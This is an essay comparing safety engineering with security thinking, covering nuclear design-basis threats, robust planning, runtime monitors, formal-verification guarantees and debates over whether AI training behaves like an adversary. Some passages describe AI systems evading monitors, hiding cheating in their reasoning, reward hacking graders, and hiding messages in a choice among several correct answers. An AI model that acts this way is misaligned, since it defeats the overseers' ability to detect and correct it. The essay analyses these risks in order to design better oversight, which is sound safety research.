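Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million times. But few backups are fully independent. If 5% of each pump's failures come from something that also stops the other, such as dirty fuel, both fail about once in 20,000 times, which is fifty times as often. Shared causes can disable backups even without an attacker, as at Fukushima, where a single wave disabled generators, pumps and wiring.

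A saboteur who can reach the fuel tank can stop both pumps at the first attempt, so neither one in 20,000 nor one in a million describes the danger. Separate fuel tanks would help, but the one-in-a-million estimate still wouldn't apply, because the saboteur could break one pump and then the other. Independent backups multiply the odds against a random failure, but they may only add to a saboteur's work.

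The feedback an opponent gets largely determines whether the work of getting past several safeguards adds up or multiplies. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 30 tries are enough.

Suppose two programs check AI policies, and each wrongly accepts one bad policy in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a developer who submits random bad policies will need about a million attempts to get one past both. But a developer who sees each program's score separately can search instead, changing a bad policy until one program accepts it and then until the other does, as long as the second set of changes doesn't undo the first. If both programs were trained on the same examples, a policy that gets past one may also get past the other without further changes.

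Security planners at nuclear plants therefore look at combinations of equipment. A *target set* is a group of components and actions whose loss together could lead to a serious release of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) would require owners to identify the *achievable* target sets. A set is achievable if the assumed attackers could disable it, workers could not remedy the loss in time, and the loss would irreversibly take radiation doses above the reference limits. Analysts identify these sets by working out whether the attackers could reach everything in them, not by multiplying failure probabilities.

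Distance can prevent attackers from disabling every component in a target set. Two pumps at opposite ends of a site are safer from a small group than two pumps in one room, but the group may still be able to reach both at once if it splits into two teams.

Brown and Cox argue that an analyst who scores each substation in an electricity grid separately learns little about whether a few simultaneous attacks would black out a region. They recommend finding the worst damage that an attacker with given abilities could do to the whole network, then placing spare capacity where it would reduce that damage most.

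### Repairs after an attack

After an accident, investigators find the cause and engineers remove it. Suppose a plant has ten weaknesses, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident in any year. The chance of at least one accident is then about 10% a year. Each repair lowers that chance by roughly one percentage point, and the reduction lasts.

A saboteur needs only one weakness. If a system has ten weaknesses that are equally easy to exploit, a saboteur who makes one attempt a year will succeed every year until all ten are repaired.

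Repairs work much better if some weaknesses are harder to exploit than others. Suppose one takes a week to exploit, another two weeks, and so on up to ten, and the saboteur has five weeks. Repairing the easiest one only forces the saboteur to spend two weeks instead of one. Repairing the five easiest stops the saboteur, because each of the other five takes more than five weeks to exploit. Accident statistics would give no reason to repair the easiest ones first, since all ten cause accidents equally often.

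Nobody knows in advance how many weaknesses a system has or how quickly they become harder to find. New attackers could still beat KataGo, a Go program, after three kinds of repair.

Records of past attacks can also lead defenders to make the wrong repair. In Brown and Cox's invented figures, the defenders know only the totals, while the attackers know which attacks they gave to their elite members.

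| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for both groups. The totals make the defences against A look four times as weak as those against B only because the elite attackers nearly always used A. If the defenders strengthen their protection against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

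Fewer accidents usually mean that a plant has become safer, but a change in the number of attacks is harder to interpret. Bier points out that better protection may drive terrorists to methods that cost them more but also kill more people, and that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working.

### The design-basis threat

Nuclear regulators use both ways of thinking, with one design basis for accidents and another for attacks.

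A *design-basis accident* is an event, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, that engineers assume will happen so that they can show the plant would keep the harm within limits. The newest American reactor licensing rule states its requirements for such accidents partly in terms of radiation dose, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

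A *design-basis threat* describes an opponent rather than an event. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines it by the "type, composition, and capabilities" of an adversary. The attackers can choose any plan within those capabilities.

Let $x$ be the design of a plant, including its guards, and let $h$ be the harm that results. An accident analysis checks that

$$h(x,e) \le L \quad \text{for every event } e \text{ in } E,$$

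where $L$ is the limit and $E$ is a list of events. A threat analysis checks that

$$h(x,p) \le L \quad \text{for every plan } p \text{ in } P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ contains every plan that the assumed attackers could carry out against this particular design. If the owner moves a pump, the pipe break on the accident list stays the same, but the attackers may now have a better plan. The owner has to search for it again.

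The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which revised the threat after the September 2001 attacks, assumes these opponents can attack in many ways. They may come as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They are willing to die, know which equipment matters, and may have help from an employee. They can use a vehicle bomb on land or water, and the rule also covers cyberattacks.

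To decide how many attackers to assume, the commission's staff analysed the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks, including the rare large ones. They also studied attacks on guarded sites and terrorists' training manuals, and consulted intelligence and police agencies. The estimate therefore rests partly on statistics, but it isn't obvious what counts as one attack. Nineteen men carried out the September 2001 attacks. The US government's annual terrorism report treated these as four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams. Members of the public wanted the rule to assume at least 19 attackers, and the commission refused.

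The design-basis threat is less severe than the worst case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued that there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine, so its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. The rule then caps the threat at the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to resist. Critics suspected that the commission had set this cap to save owners money. The commission denied this and pointed out that the law reserves the most powerful weapons for soldiers and police.

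Designers leave out an accident when they judge it too unlikely, but the commission left out some attacks because of who is responsible for stopping them, not how likely they are. It left out attacks from the air because stopping an aircraft takes missiles, which are the military's responsibility, and it left out attacks by enemy states for a similar reason. These omissions are public, so people planning an attack can read about them.

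The commission addressed the threat from aircraft by relying on stricter airline security and ordering plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. Its studies of a limited number of plants found a low likelihood that a crash would both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health. A 2009 rule required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of an aircraft crash, but the commission is now ending that requirement, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

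Regulators publish the general features of the threat but keep the exact numbers and weapons secret. In Bier's model, by contrast, the defender does better when attackers can see how much protection each site has, because they then avoid the well-protected ones. The two policies are compatible because a plant can show its fences and guards while hiding the details that would help an attacker choose a plan. Brown and Cox's example shows how much harm an attacker's research can do.

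### Testing the defence with mock attacks

An owner can't list every plan in $P(x)$, so the regulator has tested plants with mock attacks since 1991. In a *force-on-force* exercise, a team playing the attackers tries to reach a target set and simulate its destruction. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the interval between these inspections fell from eight years to three after September 2001.

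In April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out regulator-led exercises. After 2028 owners will run the exercises while the regulator observes. The regulator will still choose the target, but owners will have a say in how the attackers plan and break in. Reports will no longer label a result "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior official at the regulator, told Nuclear News that the exercises will be more realistic because owners know their plants best, and that both sides learn more when they aren't thinking about who won.

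Groom is right that inside knowledge makes a mock attack stronger. But a mock attack is useful only if somebody tries hard to find the best plan, and an owner who has to pay for any weakness has a reason not to. Volkswagen and Celotex also knew their products better than the inspectors did, and they used that knowledge to get misleading test results.

The rule that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed in June 2026 would go further. It would keep the design-basis threat but drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant, and it would let owners rely on the police alone if the commission approves. A plant that could show it had no achievable target sets, even without guards or action by its staff, would be exempt from most of the physical security requirements. Plants would have to keep radiation doses below reference limits, rather than prevent serious damage to the reactor core.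 The commission estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long campaigned for stronger nuclear security, objects that police officers may arrive late and lack the training to fight terrorists. The organisation also warns that the dose limits would permit a larger release than the one at Three Mile Island in 1979.

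A plant designed so that no small group could cause a serious release would be better than one that depends on guards, and owners who build one would benefit under the proposal. For existing plants, the case for fewer guards is harder to judge. Years without an attack could mean that few people want to attack a reactor, or that the guards have deterred those who do. If the guards have deterred them, those years are little evidence of what will happen with fewer guards.

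## Guarantees meant to hold against any search

If no small group could cause a disaster at a nuclear plant, it wouldn't matter how many people wanted to try. Several proposals for AI aim at guarantees of this kind, which would hold no matter how hard an attacker, a planner or a training process searched. Most of these proposals also prevent the system from doing some useful work.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

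A planner with a single world model tends to choose plans that the model overrates. Engineers can prevent this by using a set $M$ of world models and scoring each policy by the lowest reward it earns in any of them. If the set includes the real world, then

$$J_w(\pi) \ge \min_{m \in M} J_m(\pi) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $J_w$ is the real expected reward and $J_m$ the reward in model $m$. Because the inequality covers every policy, it covers the winner too, whether the planner compared ten policies or ten billion. The winner's real expected reward may be higher than its score but can't be lower.

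In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for computing such plans. They started from the *Markov decision process*, a description of a system whose next state depends, with some probability, only on its present state and the action taken. In a *robust* Markov decision process, each state $s$ and action $a$ has a whole set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions $p$ over the next state. The value of a state is

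$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \right],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ the discount on later ones. For each action, nature picks the distribution that is worst for the planner, and the planner then takes the action with the best worst case. For many kinds of set, this takes little more computing than planning with one model.

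Suppose the cleaning robot has to clean the landing at the top of a staircase. Cleaning fast earns 10 points, but if the robot slides it falls down the stairs and scores −90. Cleaning slowly earns 6 points, and the robot never slides. If a fast robot slides with probability $p$, its average score is

$$10(1-p) - 90p = 10 - 100p.$$

The engineers' best estimate of $p$ is 1%, which gives an average score of 9, so an ordinary planner cleans fast. But the engineers have tested only one kind of floor and can't rule out a $p$ as high as 20%. At 20% the average score is −10, so a robust planner cleans slowly.

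Cleaning slowly loses 3 points a day if the estimate of 1% is right and gains 16 if the true figure is 20%. Someone who weighed the two cases by their probability would clean slowly only if the chance of the bad floor was above 3/19, or about 16%. A robust planner ignores that chance and would clean slowly even if it were one in a million. That makes sense if somebody might polish the landing to break the robot. If nobody is going to touch the floor, the planner is making the mistake Wiener warned scientists against, which is to suspect nature of cheating.

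Now suppose the engineers admit that a slow robot might slide too, up to 10% of the time. Its worst average score is then $6 - 96 \times 0.1$, or −3.6.

| Action | Best estimate | Worst case, slow robot never slides | Worst case, slow robot may slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fast | 9 | −10 | −10 |
| Clean slowly | 6 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the wider set of models, the robust choice is for the robot to stay on the charger and leave the landing dirty. Adding a model to the set can lower an action's worst-case score but never raise it. An engineer who adds every possibility can therefore end up with a guarantee that only an idle robot satisfies.

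The usual methods are also more cautious than the engineers' knowledge requires, because they assume the worst case separately for each state and action. A real floor might be slippery everywhere on wet days and nowhere on dry ones, but in the calculation it can be slippery wherever the robot is. Engineers can model the connection between tiles, but finding the best policy then becomes much harder in general.

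Dalrymple's original 2024 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme limits this pessimism by using both kinds of uncertainty. It asks for a proof that

$$P(\text{harm} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \text{ in } I,$$

where $I$ is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Engineers can use frequencies for chance events within each condition, and need the worst case only for the question of which condition is the real one.

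### People who might do anything

Modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, works best where physics limits what people can do.

Suppose a robot must never be moving when it touches a person, and its engineers assume that people can walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot travels at 1 metre per second and needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. A person could walk a metre in that half second, so the robot must start braking whenever anyone is within 1.25 metres. It can't pass a person at full speed in a narrow corridor. At 0.2 metres per second it needs only 21 centimetres of clearance, so it can creep past. The engineers don't have to predict where anyone will walk, but the robot has to travel more slowly near people.

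No comparable limit applies to what people do after reading a message. If the model of readers allows every possible reaction, almost any message could prompt a reaction that ends in harm, and only a chatbot that never replies would meet the guarantee.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct if the temperature is 20, and that may be all a safety proof needs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software researcher who maintains a widely used testing tool, replied in the comments that it is "risible" to expect such models to be both correct and informative enough to prove anything worthwhile. Another commenter asked how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, which Ammann's temperature example doesn't explain.

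The 2024 thesis partly solves the problem of sets that are too wide. Its sample specification counts harm only to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing, and requires the probability of such harm to be below one in 10,000. If a child carries the cleaning robot into the nursery, the robot would have ended up there even if it had done nothing, so the event no longer rules out every policy. But this doesn't help with the chatbot, because its messages can change what people do.

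Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI system could carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if it could predict the results reliably. This inference is weak because an attacker needs accurate predictions for only one plan, while a verifier needs them for every plan the system might choose.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

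If no model is accurate everywhere, engineers can try to keep the system in situations where its model is accurate. A *runtime monitor* compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and switches control to a simpler backup when the two don't match. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has to satisfy a smaller set of core safety rules, and its world model relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

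Ammann describes a version called the *black-box simplex architecture*, which has an advanced controller and a simple baseline controller. Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. A checker predicts the system's state a couple of steps ahead and tests whether the baseline controller could still return the system to safety from there. If it couldn't, the baseline controller takes over immediately.

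In the corridor example, the baseline controller stops the robot. In the conservative model, one "forward" moves the robot at most three tiles, so the checker allows "forward" only when the nursery is at least four tiles away and otherwise sends "stop". The proof assumes nothing about the planner that issues the commands, so it holds for any planner, including one that somebody has trained to get into the nursery. It holds however long the planner searches, provided the three-tile limit is correct and the brakes, the distance sensor and the checker work as assumed.

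A system that switches to a fallback when an alarm goes off needs that fallback to be safe. A cleaning robot can simply stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and switching off a power grid endangers hospital patients. An attacker who can set off the alarm may be able to keep the system in its fallback mode, where it does little useful work.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest short deployment periods. A system would run for a fixed time and then shut down or go into a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. Each proof would be easier because it would cover fewer steps. But if the model errs with probability 0.00001 at each step, the probability of staying safe is at least 99% over 1,000 steps and at least 90% over ten such periods, the same bound as for one run of 10,000 steps. The pauses reduce the total risk only if engineers use them to find and correct errors in the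 model.

Hatfield-Dodds likes runtime monitoring but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" for anyone who had a real guarantee. He is right about an unconditional guarantee, but no one has proposed one. The proof establishes that the system is safe if the model is right, and a monitor checks whether the model is right. The safety claim is therefore no more reliable than the monitor, and engineers have to estimate how often the monitor fails.

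### Exceedances that leave no trace in the data

A monitor may detect an error too late. If the robot slides two tiles instead of one on a polished floor, the distance sensor shows the difference, but by then the robot may be in the nursery.

Errors in probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model predicts slides on 1% of moves, but they actually happen on 2%. After 100 moves, the monitor would typically have recorded two slides instead of the predicted one, which could easily be luck. It takes roughly 1,500 moves to tell the two rates apart with 95% reliability.

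Some errors never cause a disagreement between the model's predictions and the robot's readings. Suppose the model contains only the robot's distance from the nursery, and a toddler has fallen asleep on the corridor floor. As the robot approaches the child, every distance reading matches the prediction, so lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't help.

Learned models are especially prone to this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A model trained to predict reward can therefore discard that variable, and a monitor that relies on the model's summary of the situation would then lack it too. They also warn that when a predictor and an evaluator share data or internal representations, they may fail together.

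A separate sensor, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper, would detect some of what the model leaves out. Engineers could also make the robot stop whenever its camera detects anything unfamiliar, but in a house with children it would stop for every new toy.

Search makes undetected harm more likely. If each alarm lowers a system's score, training favours plans that set off no alarms. Some of those plans are safe, and others do harm that the monitor can't detect. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a main system is more likely to exploit a "helper" system, such as a monitor, if training directly rewards it for the helper's output, and less likely if its goal has little to do with that output. Developers should therefore avoid training a system on its monitor's alarms. The small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report illustrates this risk,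 since direct pressure on the written reasoning made words about cheating rarer while the solutions showed more signs of it.

### Specifications that allow the search to stop

Dalrymple and colleagues require safety specifications to have an upper limit, so that a system can satisfy them completely and "relieve optimisation pressure". For example, a planner told to clean eight rooms out of ten can stop when it has found a plan that does so, while one told to make the floor as clean as possible can always look for a better plan.

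The benefit depends on how demanding the target is. Suppose a system draws plans at random from some base distribution and keeps the first that meets the target. If a share $g$ of all plans meet it, each of those becomes $1/g$ times as likely. If one plan in ten meets the target, a one-in-a-million failure happens at most once in 100,000 choices. If only one plan in 100,000 meets it, the limit rises to one in ten. The system behaves like a quantilizer, except that how strongly it selects depends on how hard the task is.

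The calculation doesn't apply to a planner that constructs its plans instead of drawing them at random, since it may arrive at any plan that meets the target, however rare. The target's wording also affects which plans it looks for. If the target is "Be as sure as possible that eight rooms are clean", the planner can keep getting closer to the upper limit of 100%, for example by locking the family out so that nobody brings in mud. If the target is "Be at least 99% sure", it can stop once it reaches 99%.

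A safety specification that a system can satisfy doesn't limit the search for performance. If the owner asks for the most cleaning that the safety limit allows, the planner will look for plans that go right up to the limit. Developers who compete on performance have a strong reason to ask for this.

Ammann suggests a different restriction for an AI system that people keep isolated and use only for its answers: requiring proof that each answer is the only correct one. Without this, the system might hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. A choice among 1,024 acceptable answers can carry ten bits of information, but a system with only one acceptable answer can only give it or decline, which is one bit. This protection doesn't depend on how clever the system is, but few useful tasks have only one right answer. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked what fraction of economically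 valuable work would qualify.

### Turner's argument against searching for the best score

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to build a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan and then try to make the scoring foolproof. Such a search favors plans that the scoring rule overrates, and Turner doubts that anyone can make a rule good enough to prevent this. Simplifying the goal doesn't help much, because a powerful search would find errors in a rule for counting diamonds just as it would in a rule for human happiness.

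He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other, he comes to care about plans that his mother would rate as hard work. The two behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans more highly if they involve him. As the second boy gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends less time on schoolwork and more near the gym. The first boy has no reason to do this, because it wouldn't be hard work.

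Turner adds that sensible agents don't compare every possible plan. A person going to the shops, for example, thinks of two or three routes. An agent that really wanted diamonds would avoid ways of thinking likely to lead it to plans that only seem to produce diamonds, because following them would leave it with fewer diamonds.

Critics object that if wide searches work better, developers who use them may outcompete those who don't. They also argue that people talk themselves into disastrous ideologies without comparing every possible plan, so a narrower search can still run into dangerous errors, and that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen value. Turner accepts that an agent with bad values would be dangerous and does not claim to have a method that keeps all the benefits of search without the risks.

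Turner is right that designs that pit a planner against its own scoring rule are wasteful. But a guarantee based on this argument would replace assumptions about floors and brakes with an assumption about an AI system's motives. Engineers can measure how far a robot slides, but they can't test its motives as reliably.

### A proof that a superintelligence could not break

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only defence that doesn't weaken as attackers get cleverer. Nobody, however intelligent, can find two even numbers with an odd sum. Similarly, if a theorem establishes that no input opens a lock without the key, neither a child nor a superintelligence can find an input that does.

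This is true of the theorem, but attackers have repeatedly got past verified systems by exploiting assumptions about the hardware, as in the Rowhammer attacks on computer memory. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs to cover the hardware too. In the plan summarised by Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both of them, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification. They would then combine these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts.

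The hardware would also have to reveal tampering. In a method called *zeroization*, a device keeps its secret keys inside a protected case and erases them if it detects an intrusion. Without the keys, the device can't prove its identity and other machines reject it, so it is useless to an attacker who opens the case. Proposed uses include AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or that their owners can switch off remotely.

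The guarantee still requires every possible intrusion to trigger the erasure. To prove this, engineers need a description of everything an attacker could do to the case, including methods nobody has tried. They could in principle derive one from the laws of physics, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest also requiring the device to stay within conditions where those laws are known to be accurate. They acknowledge that the computation would be immense.

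Omohundro maintains that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Others have objected that engineers can't calculate much from it directly. Engineers model friction, fluids and semiconductors with separate approximations, which they check by experiment. Even with a complete theory of the particles in a chip, they would therefore still be far from proving how the chip will behave.

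### Dickson's critique and Omohundro's reply

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has a proof for a complete physical system. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check the software that controlled the landing, but they proved nothing about the parachute or the wind. By an estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

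Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both criticize a proposal to require proof that whatever a DNA-making machine produces is harmless. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, whereas a human body has trillions of cells and an infection can last for years. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would need roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He thinks a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people studied the threats directly.

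Defenders answer that the serious proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a machine that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. A computer can determine whether a sequence matches a list by comparing strings of letters. But such a proof doesn't show that a sequence missing from the list is harmless, and someone who wants to do harm will look for one that is missing.

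Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems so that proofs are possible, rather than having to verify existing ones, much as an architect chooses shapes whose strength engineers can calculate. He expected that AI would soon be able to produce such designs, with their proofs, quickly and cheaply. He said he mainly wants to protect infrastructure, by showing that attackers "in a specified class" can't break it. His guarantee is therefore similar to security planned around a design-basis threat, except that it relies on a proof instead of guards.

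The reply is convincing for a lock or a network connection, where the theorem is about the thing engineers are protecting. It is much less convincing for a proof that a system will do no damage elsewhere. Suppose a program sends ordinary requests to databases across the internet, and a certain sequence of them triggers an unknown bug in one database. To prove the program harmless, its designers would need a model of every database it might contact, including the bugs, which careful design of the program can't provide.

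Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters switch between two cases, pointing to closed, well-understood systems when they argue that guarantees are feasible and to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann is more careful in her essay, presenting the approach as worth serious investment but not as a solution to all the risks of AI.

By 2025 some advocates of formal methods were describing proof as one layer of defence among several. They argued that a proof can remove the gap between a program and its specification, but not the gap between the specification and the world, or leaks through hardware that the specification omits. They wanted to use proofs to strengthen widely used software and build better barriers around AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds, who calls verification an important part of a portfolio, would probably agree with most of this.

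### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The Safeguarded AI programme has moved in the same direction. Its 2024 thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within proved safety limits. The hope was that countries would agree to use the most powerful AI only with a gatekeeper in place. By the thesis's estimate, this might work if it made superhuman AI agents safe to release in under 15 years and if AI used this way meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

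In the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that AI has advanced faster than the programme expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is now less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building tools for modelling and proof. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end at the end of 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed total backing of £59 million and invited applications for cybersecurity work. Some of the theoretical projects had closed by then, but others continued, including one at Oxford on certifying AI agents.

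In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent messages over their own wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

A firewall is a sensible choice because its world model has to describe messages and processors, not people, and hired attackers can test it within weeks. It protects a power grid from an AI system, but it does not limit what that system does elsewhere, which the gatekeeper was meant to do. The new thesis still includes, as a later step, physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a certified backup. Ammann expects the most important uses of the tools to come from other people after the programme ends.

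## The case for and against treating AI as a security problem

ARIA's firewall will face attackers from its first day, so its designers have an obvious reason to learn from past attacks. Researchers disagree about whether the same experience is the best guide to guarantees for AI systems in general. The argument that it is has five premises:

1. A guarantee holds only relative to a world model.
2. The world model is wrong somewhere that matters.
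3. The AI system, or somebody attacking it, compares a very large number of plans.
4. Comparing plans favours the ones that depend on the model's errors.
5. Safety engineering assumes that hazards don't depend on the design.

If all five are true, people should judge a guarantee by what attackers have done to similar ones rather than by how often floods or worn parts make a sound design fail.

Nobody disputes that a guarantee depends on a model, because Dalrymple and colleagues include this in the definition. A model of a household or an economy is almost certainly wrong somewhere, though a model of a lock may not be. Most of the disagreement is about what search does and what safety engineers assume.

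### Search without an enemy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) as a dialogue between a computer security expert and a philanthropist. The expert imagines a computer that receives a billion one-kilobyte messages a second. Of the about $10^{2400}$ possible messages, $10^{100}$ make the computer misbehave. The probability that a random message is one of these is $10^{-2300}$, so chance would not produce one before the end of the universe, but somebody who understands the program may be able to write one.

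The philanthropist concludes that the difficulty comes from having a clever enemy. The expert replies that this is almost right, but the optimization matters more than the adversary. Any process that selects for unusual states can produce some that the programmer never imagined.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made the same point in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He asked his audience to imagine a program with a dozen flaws, none of which matters in ordinary use. If each flaw appears by chance in one session in 1,000, independently of the others, all twelve appear together once in $10^{36}$ sessions, but an attacker can trigger them one after another. Soares thinks AI alignment is difficult because, like attackers, AI systems search through very many possibilities, and the highest-scoring option is often an extreme one that nobody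 considered.

One of his examples involves no enemy. Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The winning circuit worked as a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers, and it did not use the capacitor they had provided. The researchers had not considered radio waves, but the program tested its circuits on real hardware, where radio waves were present.

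*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) explains why strong search also requires a more exact goal. If we draw some random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, we always keep either the smallest or the largest. The table shows how likely we are to keep the largest when we measure distance from 0.499, and when we change that value slightly to 0.501.

| Numbers drawn | Furthest from 0.499 | Furthest from 0.501 |
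|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

An error of 0.002 in the target hardly matters with ten numbers but reverses the result with a million. A developer who tests a goal on a weak system could therefore miss an error that determines what a stronger one does.

Garrabrant calls certainty that an AI system is safe an impossibly high standard, and he does not ask for it. He also accepts that approximate science would be good enough against an asteroid, a plague or global warming. The plague is a doubtful example, since germs adapt to drugs, but the asteroid is a good one, because its path does not depend on small errors in astronomers' calculations.

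Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, also by Yudkowsky, describes the difference between building bridges and computer security in logical terms. A bridge engineer has to find one design that works:

$$\exists x : \text{$x$ stands up}.$$

A security engineer has to find a design that survives every attack its opponents can think of:

$$\exists x \;\forall p : \text{attack $p$ fails against $x$}.$$

Bridge engineers, like security engineers, have to plan for the worst case, because a bridge must stand up under every load in its design basis. But they can usually work out which load is the worst, and it tends to remain the worst after they change a girder. In security, the worst case can change with the design, as it does for a nuclear plant that has to withstand a design-basis threat.

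### Pressure from a system that learns

Sceptics accepted that enemies search for weaknesses but asked what would put pressure on a safety guarantee when there is no enemy. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* (2024) argues that learning is enough. Developers rely on assumptions, for example that a system trained only to predict text will not learn to make long-term plans. No amount of intelligence can break a true assumption, but if the assumption is false, a better learner is more likely to discover the truth and act on it. The developers would then be safer with a worse learner, although they are trying to build a better one.

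The essay's best example is a biology experiment in which Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects that had few adults, to see whether they would evolve to restrain their breeding. In some groups fertility did fall, and in others the insects took longer to mature. But in some groups the adults ate more of the eggs and larvae. Wade was selecting for small populations, and the insects evolved several ways to produce them without knowing that he or his selection rule existed.

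A commenter objected that a false assumption can do harm whether or not the system discovers the error. A nuclear reactor, for example, can fail without understanding anything. A system might also know that an assumption is false and do nothing about it.

Both objections are correct, so the premise about search needs a condition. Knowing about an error makes a system more dangerous only if using the error improves its score or helps it get something else it is pursuing. Wade's insects ate the larvae because his selection favored groups that did. If he had also rejected every group with signs of cannibalism, he would have got less cannibalism, or perhaps cannibalism that was harder to see.

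### Pope's reply

In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope, who then put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, published a long reply to Yudkowsky. He doubts that intuitions from computer security help much in predicting how hard alignment is. Most fields do without them, and he thinks a parent would be wrong to apply a security mindset to a child's values.

Pope's main argument is that a training method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time will go on doing so, because the laws that govern training are not "thinking back". Attackers, by contrast, adapt to a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks until it blocks almost none. Users do try to trick chatbots into misbehaving, but Pope observes that the chatbots do not steer ordinary conversations towards tricks that would work on them.

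He is right that training is not a strategic attacker, but the argument from search requires only an optimizer, and training is one. As a commenter told him, training is neutral but still searches through possible programs for one that scores well, so developers have to consider what else might score well. Developers also usually run a method more than once. When they correct a grader and train again, the new run can select for programs that exploit the remaining errors. Later training versions of o3 depended more on what their grader supposedly rewarded, which is some evidence that this kind of selection has effects.

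Pope also points out that neural networks tolerate changes unusually well. Researchers can often rearrange a trained network's layers or make a larger version, and it still works, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size would explode. This shows that networks survive changes that nobody chose in order to cause harm. The image classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested also survived most random noise, but small changes in particular directions still caused errors.

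Pope has a better argument about values. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone act badly, and decent people stay decent largely by avoiding such situations. An AI system that wanted to keep its values would also search for ways to protect them, and a more capable one would do this better. Turner's design argument relies on the same idea. If the idea is right, search reduces the danger from some of the system's errors, contrary to the fourth premise. But developers would first have to give the system those values and know that they had succeeded.

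That makes the 99% important. Suppose developers build 50 systems with Pope's method, and each independently has a 1% chance of bad values. The chance that at least one has them is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

Pope calls such a method very close to a full solution. That would be true if people could notice a bad system and retrain it, but a 99% success rate would be far too low if one bad system could do irreversible harm.

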